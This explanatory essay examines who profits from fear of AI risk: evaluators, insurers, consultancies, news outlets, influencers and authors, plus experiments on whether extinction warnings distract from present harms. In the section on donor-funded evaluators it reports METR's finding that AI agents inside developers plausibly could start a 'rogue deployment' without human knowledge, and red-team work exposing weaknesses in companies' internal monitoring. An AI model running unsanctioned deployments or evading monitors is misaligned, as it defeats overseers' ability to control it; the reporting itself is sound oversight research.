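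Nobody can rule out any of these forecasts, but forecasts of young markets tend to run high. A small industry can grow very fast for a few years because each new contract is large relative to existing revenue. The survey omits firms that have closed, so the survivors look typical. Sellers are also optimistic. In the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, 58% of the AI businesses surveyed expected revenue to grow by at least half within a year. A firm that grew by half every year until 2035 would be about 86 times as large as in 2024.

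A consultancy that sells AI assurance can also overestimate the market because it often extrapolates from its own clients. Suppose 30% of them plan to spend £100,000 on AI assurance. If the same share of 10,000 large companies did so, the market would be £300 million. But the clients were already interested enough to hire a consultancy, and if only 5% of the 10,000 would buy, the market is £50 million. The consultancy has little reason to look for the mistake, since the larger figure helps it persuade clients and its own investors.

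Sellers also choose which forecast to repeat. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, which announced that the trade body would lead the industry advisory group for the government's assurance consortium, quoted the ministry's published market forecast of "nearly £19 billion". ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, also quoted it. Both kept the condition that the market would need the right support.

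The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that a 2025 study found 66 firms selling security for AI and a 2026 study found 111. Some of this growth is real, but part of it may come from researchers getting better at finding such firms.

### Evaluators whom developers pay

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Spread evenly, Accenture's minimum would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of $74.2 billion, as given in NDTV Profit's *Accenture Q4 Revenue Beats Estimates At $18.7B*.

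Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation work, but much more of its business depends on Anthropic's success. The two had already agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe, its consultants would have to explain that to the clients they had persuaded to install it.

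The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators without "other significant commercial business" with the developers. Accenture fails that test. It does better on the looser one in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it, because Accenture is too big to depend on any one customer.

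Anthropic paid Accenture directly because it thought the work urgent, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common fund that all the leading developers would pay into. Such a fund would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator and paying it directly, though the industry would still be paying for its own inspection.

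Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when manufacturers pay for tests of their own products. A 2017 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions favourable to the product. Sponsors can get this result without anyone lying, for example by comparing the product with a weak treatment.

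Political campaigning may also increase demand for outside checks. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of leading AI developers (Fortune, 2026). If he persuades legislators, firms like Accenture will gain customers. In Yandle's terms, Brundage would be the Baptist, and the audit firms would not need to campaign.

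### Evaluators whom donors pay

METR, the non-profit that studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from their employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had promised about $71 million in six months.

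A safety group that lives on grants may find it easier to raise money when people are alarmed, and reporting that the danger was much smaller than expected would weaken its case for the next grant. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group's first Frontier Risk Report, based on internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge. The finding fits this incentive because worried donors would be pleased to have funded it, but that has no bearing on whether it is correct.

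METR also needs access, which creates pressure in the other direction, because developers decide whom to let in and can change their minds, as the British institute reportedly found with Mythos 5.1. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Joe Benton, who complained about AI companies' safety spending when he left Anthropic, now works at METR. He may still have friends at Anthropic, so it is hard to say which way he would lean.

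A group in this position might be tempted to call AI dangerous in general but the developers that host the group fairly responsible, which would please donors without annoying those developers. METR's published work doesn't fit this pattern very well. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, and in October METR reported the same about OpenAI's. But a developer that volunteers for such a test expects it to find something, and publishing faults it can repair may help its reputation.

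The alternative to relying on invited evaluators is to rely on the companies alone. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the summer's break-ins or made anyone disclose them. OpenAI could not have kept one of them entirely to itself, though, because Hugging Face's staff had noticed the attack on their own servers.

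#### Investors among the donors

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that donations do not make evaluators independent if the donors made their money from AI. Bak-Coleman found that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September letter, shared donors and staff, and that some of the donors had invested in AI companies. He compares this to oil investors using a charity to fund groups that inspect BP and Shell.

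A cruder version spread much further when Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed in a post with nearly 5 million views that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, used his stake in Anthropic to fund METR through a chain of charities. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares belonged entirely to his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. METR's published list of donors, which is incomplete, does not include his foundation. The article also put METR's "annualized" commitments at $142 million, which it got by doubling $71 million on the assumption that donors would promise the same amount again in the next six months.

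The case of Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, is easier to establish, because most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes is his. METR and Epoch AI both list grants that the fund recommended, and Epoch AI also received $600,000 directly from Tallinn. METR bans gifts from developers' employees but not from developers' investors. Tallinn's support for a pause suggests he does not give to protect his shares.

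Epoch AI, which reviewed Anthropic's claims about Mythos, publishes its financial interests, so the public can weigh them. It says it has received about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, at prices meant to match those of industry consultants, and it keeps part of its savings in AI and chip shares. Alarm may please its donors, but good news would raise the value of its shares, and its customers include the companies it compares.

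### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers. Suppose it insures 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. Claims will average $10 million. If the insurer thinks the chance is 0.5%, it might charge each company $6,000, collect $6 million and lose $4 million on average. If it knows the chance is 1% and charges $12,000, it makes $2 million on average.

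An insurer can profit from customers overestimating the risk, at least for a time. If customers believe the chance is 2%, they may accept a price of $20,000, and the insurer makes $10 million. An insurer profits most when its customers are frightened and its own private estimate is accurate. A rival with the same estimate can undercut it by charging $12,000, but AI insurance is new, with few sellers and few past claims from which a rival could work out the right price.

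If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault could hit them all at once. The average yearly cost is still $10 million if that happens in one year out of a hundred, but in the bad year the insurer owes $1 billion. Collecting that much in premiums at $12,000 per customer would take 83 years. An insurer can reasonably refuse such business even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions help to create a market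 for separate AI insurance, because companies whose ordinary policies no longer cover AI have a reason to buy it.

Some insurers already sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors, including chatbots' mistakes. Another start-up, AIUC, sells audits and insurance for AI agents together. One of its founders, Rajiv Dattani, is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer. Selling both gives AIUC a reason to audit strictly, because the insurers behind the policy will have to pay if the audit is too lenient. Accenture, by contrast, would not have to pay if its evaluators overlooked a danger at Anthropic. Deloitte, which advises the insurance industry, estimated in 2024 that premiums for AI insurance could reach $4.7 billion a year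 by 2032.

The insured losses are mostly mundane. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Some claims are far larger, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Anthropic's settlement was thus at least five times what OpenAI, one of the largest developers, could reportedly insure. Anthropic has warned shareholders that a disaster might exceed what the whole insurance industry could pay. This warning is consistent with the insurers' own caution and gives Anthropic no obvious sales advantage.

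### The year 2000 bug

American insurers wrote similar exclusions in the late 1990s for the year 2000 computer bug. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banks would miscalculate interest and that power stations would shut down. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Gartner, a research firm that sold advice on the problem, estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

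Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and more than 150 pregnant women were given wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Some people concluded that consultants had invented the danger, while those who had done the repairs replied that the repairs had worked.

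A quiet New Year was only weak evidence that the danger had not been real. Suppose someone had thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 95% chance that the repairs would prevent it. A quiet New Year was then almost as likely if the danger was real (95%) as if it was not (100%), so their estimate of the danger should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

Countries that made few repairs are more informative. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that places such as Italy and South Korea had spent far less than the United States or Australia but had no more trouble. If a serious millennium bug had a 60% chance of causing disaster in a country that made few repairs, a quiet New Year there should lower the estimated probability that the bug was serious from 50% to about 29%. Even this evidence is limited, because such countries used software that American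 companies had already repaired, and their firms could fix small faults as they appeared. Still, Quiggin's comparison makes it likely that much of the money was spent on unnecessary work, especially in small businesses and schools.

Consultants and programmers would have earned the same fees whether the Y2K bug was a grave danger or a minor one. But their clients could check the warnings, for instance by setting a test machine's clock to 1 January 2000 and seeing whether the payroll program still worked. Evaluators can also test abilities that AI models already have, such as breaking into a simulated network, but they cannot test a model that nobody has built yet.

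## What news organisations gain from alarming AI stories

Consultancies and insurers profit from fear of AI only when a customer signs a contract, but a news site can earn money as soon as a worried reader clicks. Critics therefore suspect news organisations of exaggerating the danger. The critics would be right if alarming stories brought in more readers and editors published more of them for that reason.

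### Upworthy's headline tests

The best evidence that alarm draws readers comes from Upworthy, an American site that became famous for clickbait soon after it started in 2012. Its editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story and picked the most promising ones to test. The site showed each visitor one of these at random and recorded the clicks. Random assignment should have made the groups of visitors alike, so any large difference in clicks must have come from the headlines. In one test, 0.79% of viewers clicked on a headline about cannabis that promised to make both sides "angry", compared with 0.58% for one that called a question "kind of important".

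*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 experiments in which Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story between January 2013 and April 2015. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard word list. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

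The 2.3% is a relative increase. On average 1.39% of viewers clicked, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%. If a site showed a headline a million times, the word would add about 320 clicks. At $20 per thousand page views, a generous price for advertising, those clicks would bring in about $6.40.

In the study, words expressing fear slightly lowered clicks, though people who cite it as proof that fear sells tend to leave this out. Robertson and colleagues had predicted the opposite before they saw the main data. Sad words raised clicks slightly, and angry words had no clear effect. A headline about extinction is both negative and frightening, so these results don't show how well it would do.

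Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reported that about 22% of its tests probably did not assign headlines properly. His best guess is that a system for storing copies of pages gave every visitor the same headline for a while, then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

Upworthy is a poor stand-in for today's AI news in other ways. It marketed itself as a positive news outlet, covered subjects such as parenting, entertainment and women's rights, and ended its tests more than seven years before ChatGPT came out. Each test also compared headlines for the same story, so the results cannot show whether a story about extinction attracts more readers than one about a new phone. An editor's choice between those two stories probably matters more than one gloomy word in a headline.

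On Facebook, negative news seems to get less engagement than other news. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) examined 6.1 million posts by 97 news outlets in six countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but about as many shares. The study was observational, and people may read about a disaster without wanting to press "like". The finding also conflicts with *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, which looked at links that readers post themselves. Negative wording probably gets a few more clicks, but its effect on other kinds of engagement is uncertain.

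### How much AI news is about catastrophe

News coverage of AI is still more positive than negative, which would be surprising if alarm paid well. In the newest large study, *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets, published between January and June 2026. Of these, 47% were positive about AI, down from 57% in 2025, while the negative share rose from 13% to 28%. Opportunities still made up 67% of all mentions of opportunities and risks.

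Sanchis also tracked 16 recurring storylines, one of which was AI as an existential threat. The four that led the coverage were AI as a source of productivity, the need for rules, AI as a trusted partner, and the race between countries. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in 2026.

Sanchis works for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for clients, and the report ends with advice for public relations staff. Its figures stop in June, before Coxon's resignation, so catastrophe may have taken up a larger share of coverage since then.

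Other recent work also finds little doom in AI coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three leading US dailies wrote cautiously about AI and gave more space to its present uses than to speculation about the future. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that coverage often stressed opportunities and that trade publications were more positive than national news media. Trade publications write for companies that buy AI and often sell advertising to companies that make it, so they may earn more from optimism than from alarm.

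Older articles give the most direct measure of catastrophe's share. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported harms from AI. Of those:

- 50.6% covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception.
- 32.9% covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination.
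- 7.2% covered existential risk.
- 1.9% covered damage to the environment.

An article could fall under several headings. The 7.2% comes to about 1,180 articles, or fewer than 3% of everything the researchers collected. But a language model sorted the articles and made mistakes. The researchers also could not open most of the articles they located, many of which were behind paywalls. If newspapers that depend on subscriptions print more about extinction, this sample would miss much of that coverage.

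Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left, 9.1% against 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at American outlets. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards broke easily. On misuse, right-leaning outlets warned that the government would make AI "woke", and left-leaning ones warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. This fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, in which a newspaper leans towards what its readers already believe. It would also happen if journalists shared their readers' politics.

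*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news coverage from 2022 to 2024 and found that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, against 13–15% in China, India and the Middle East. But North American articles on other subjects were more negative still, at 41%. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary moral, though this gap shrank to 5 points once the study controlled for negative tone.

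Most of the extra caution seems to come from a general habit of gloomy reporting. That habit may have commercial causes, but it did not make AI look worse than other news. Chinese outlets also work under censorship, so their positive coverage is a poor benchmark.

Some researchers still think the press frightens people. The abstract in the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes "systematic use of alarmist and fear-inducing language" and a study of nearly 70,000 AI headlines. This may be compatible with the calmer findings about whole articles, because headlines can be more alarming than their articles and many people read only the headline.

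### Whom reporters quote

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, studied eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Its summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The researchers complained that reporters amplified companies' claims about how useful AI would be, but did not complain about warnings.

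Reporters still rely heavily on people from the industry. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it examined, from the first three months of 2024, worked in commercial technology. The Times tended to present the academics and campaigners it quoted as sceptics, and in one case called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

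| Study | Coverage | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, 2018 study | 33% of articles relied on industry sources |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% of people quoted |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, January–June 2026 | 55% of leading commentators (30% chief executives, 25% other executives) |

These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether industry's share has grown. Sanchis's summary also puts chief executives at almost half of the commentators, which doesn't match the 30% in the chart. Governments do seem to have gained a bigger voice. In the 2018 study, only about one in eighteen British articles relied on government sources, whereas regulators were 22% of the commentators in 2026.

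The greater change is in what people from the industry say. In 2018 they were mostly promoting products, and by 2026 some of them were also warning of disaster. A reporter can now get a frightening story by calling the same companies as before.

Warnings alone did not win Anthropic much coverage. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) reports that in 2025, the year Amodei predicted the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, he had 4% of the coverage of AI leaders, against 33% for Altman and 27% for Musk. His share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis credits Anthropic's public clashes with the US government, which made its talk of safety believable. The Mythos announcement came in the same months and must have helped too. Amodei's low share in 2025 is evidence against critics' claim that predicting catastrophe is an easy way to get publicity.

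Journalists who cover AI also need interviews with the people who run AI companies, and may hesitate to annoy them. Outsiders rarely see this pressure, but *Disappointment or hype?* hints at it with its finding that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described structural barriers to holding private AI companies to account at an event covered in *The AI stories we tell* (2026). One barrier is surely that private companies publish much less than listed ones, so reporters depend on what staff choose to tell them. Anthropic's 335-page prospectus gave reporters a source that did not depend on staff goodwill.

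### Publishers' deals and lawsuits

AI companies now pay some of the news organisations that report on them. News executives hope to earn new income by licensing their articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The Associated Press signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, the Financial Times, The Atlantic, Vox Media and the Guardian followed. The largest known deal is News Corp's, which its own Wall Street Journal valued in May 2024 at more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, far more than News Corp could expect to earn from frightening headlines about AI.

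The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and spent $10.8 million on such litigation in 2024. In 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20–25 million a year. The Times gains if readers and judges think that OpenAI behaves badly. But stories about extinction would do little for its case, because they do not help prove that the companies copied its articles.

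Barakat's sample covers the three months after the Times sued. During that time, the newspaper still took two thirds of its quotations from the technology industry.

A deal doesn't guarantee friendly coverage either. When The Atlantic signed with OpenAI in 2024, it published an article by one of its editors, Damon Beres, that called the agreement a devil's bargain. One article can't show whether such deals affect coverage, because outsiders wouldn't know about a story that an editor quietly dropped.

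Publishers also depend on AI companies for readers. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew its news mostly from the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent, and that AI tools pay for and favour some outlets while using others' work for free. The University of Sydney's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows* describes the concern that chatbots will answer people's questions without sending them to news sites. Publishers therefore have good reason to fear AI as a competitor. This could make their coverage of copyright, jobs and misinformation more negative, but it gives them no particular reason to write about the end of the world.

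### Paid influencers

Groups that want to change what the public thinks of AI also pay people with large online followings. The Future of Life Institute funds creators who make videos and podcasts about AI risk through its Digital Media Accelerator. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has sponsored YouTube videos about superintelligence. Google and Microsoft pay creators to show off their AI products. WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, was paying influencers to praise American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat.

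Build American AI's campaign also promotes fear, but the fear is of losing to China. This suits the companies behind the campaign because people with that worry will want developers to go faster, whereas people worried about extinction will want them to slow down.

Viewers may not know that anyone paid for the message. American consumer rules require influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product, but federal election rules do not require them to disclose a group's payment for a political post.

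### Authors who warn and authors who debunk

Some writers make all or part of their living from arguing about AI risk. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025. Readers who doubt such warnings could buy *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, or *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

Books rarely make people rich. Under common American terms, an author gets 10% of the price on the first 5,000 hardbacks, 12.5% on the next 5,000 and 15% after that. Sales of 50,000 copies of a $30 hardback would earn $213,750. Two authors who split that and paid an agent 15% would each keep about $91,000, less than an experienced AI engineer can earn in a year. The book may bring them more through lecture fees or donations to their organisations.

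A newsletter can be a better business. If 2,000 people pay $80 a year and the platform keeps 10%, the writer makes $144,000. These readers subscribed because they liked the writer's view of AI, so the writer would risk losing them by announcing a change of mind. This applies whether the writer predicts catastrophe or mocks the prediction every week.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, accuses Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of "Panic-as-a-Business". Harris left a job at Google, started the Center for Humane Technology and campaigned against the harms of social media before he turned to AI. The Daily Beast's *The social media panic mongers have pivoted to AI* treats this change as suspicious, but also notes that he gave up a six-figure salary to begin campaigning. That makes it less likely that he started for the money, though he could still have come to depend on the cause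 later.

In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt accused the documentary *The AI Doc* of false balance for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky did write some, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than twenty years. More than a hundred AI professors signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the film-makers could have found academics to make a similar case.

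Weiss-Blatt also has an audience to keep, though she has no obvious income from it. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for her newsletter, lists only free issues. If a free newsletter makes her criticism more credible, the many essays Yudkowsky has put online for free should count in his favour too.

### Reporting a 10% chance of extinction

Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, complains in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) that reporters repeat frightening percentages and "seldom ask for evidence". He was writing about the interviews that followed Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate. He argues that companies would pay a lot for a tenth of the coverage that AI executives get by predicting disaster. His essay appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks readers for donations and invites them to march against AI. Jones considers rogue AI that builds biological weapons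 or attacks infrastructure a serious risk, and fears that the exaggeration makes people stop listening.

The complaint predates Coxon. Bristow and colleagues record that researchers who study present harms had already criticised people who fear future AI for assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly tells reporters to treat unsupported claims about future progress as speculation.

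Editors can reply that a warning from a senior insider is news whether or not it comes with a calculation. If the head of safety at an aircraft maker said there was a 10% chance that its planes would all crash, newspapers would report it without waiting to see how he got the number. It would be a fact that the person in charge of safety believed this, and the public could then demand an explanation. Someone quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* defends negative coverage in a similar way, saying that there is "no accountability in congratulating a company".

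This is a good reason to publish the number, but not to publish it without context. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Freethink also quotes, argues that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more attention. A reporter can copy a percentage from a post on X in a minute, but finding out what it means may take a day and require knowledge of the subject. Newspapers short of money could therefore repeat alarming figures without meaning to alarm people.

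Even a hurried reporter could ask what outcome a risk estimate covers and how the speaker arrived at it. An article that set Amodei's 25% beside Hubinger's "more than 10%" would make Amodei look more worried, although only Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction.

Nobody can fully supply what Jones is asking for, because there are no past extinctions from which to work out a rate. But reporters can get evidence on parts of the argument, such as the British institute's tests of whether a model can take over a simulated network. Those tests don't yield a probability of extinction, but reporting them alongside Hubinger's number would at least give readers some evidence that did not come from a person's feeling about the future.

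## Experiments on how audiences respond to warnings

Whether anyone profits from a warning about AI risk depends on how its audience responds. Customers have to buy, voters have to back a rule, or critics have to lose interest in some other complaint. Researchers can study these responses by choosing at random who sees which message, much as Upworthy tested its headlines. They have tested most thoroughly whether frightening stories about the future make people care less about present harms.

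### The distraction claim

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, published a forceful version of the distraction claim. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer bad news about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by talking about dangers that have not happened yet, so that politicians spend less time on harms that have already occurred.

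Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Policy documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 had not listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. That changed after the open letters of March and May 2023. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the May statement, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together, and thinks they probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

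ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and could have alarmed officials even without executives' warnings. The EU also passed the Act in 2024, including its rules on present uses of AI such as hiring and policing. The Commission proposed loosening the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

Philosophers have looked for the gap in the argument too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from press articles. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

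- It brings hype and investment to AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps AI companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future systems.

Another premise of the argument is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment grew, with funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise, and thought it simpler that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Some of the new money could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter, so he has an interest in rejecting the claim, though readers can check the reasoning.

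### What 10,800 people said after reading the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

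Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as biased decisions, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing or, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

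The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group:

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
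| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant when it falls below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, about three or four tests would still fall below that threshold by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

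The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though most of those changes could easily be due to chance. In the May experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The distraction claim predicts this result, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. But the June experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the other direction. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

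The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of the claim. People answered straight after reading five headlines, and years of such headlines might affect them differently. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction takes the place of another story. Hoes was cautious about the finding in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present ones.

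### Hearings and grants

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review notes that a person can worry about two things at once, but time in a Senate hearing is limited.

Researchers could test whether warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from other AI harms by counting hearings, bills and research grants before and after the spring of 2023, then comparing AI with a technology that nobody described as a threat to humanity. The evidence so far is patchy. American states passed laws on hiring software and chatbots while they were debating bills about catastrophe, though they might have passed more without the competition. Existential risk took up only 7% of the news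 articles about AI harms that Allaham and colleagues collected, but legislators may not divide their time the way newspapers divide their coverage.

### Whether warnings make voters demand laws

A company that hoped to profit from stricter laws would want its warnings to stir up voters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings do this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person saw 15 groups, and so saw each message about three times. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

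Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second worst in most population groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

Their method only ranks messages, so the one that came last might still persuade people. They are also campaigners choosing a strategy, but they think the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to make it look like a weak theme. If they are right, Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs roused voters more than his 25% estimate, though not necessarily to support the laws he wants.

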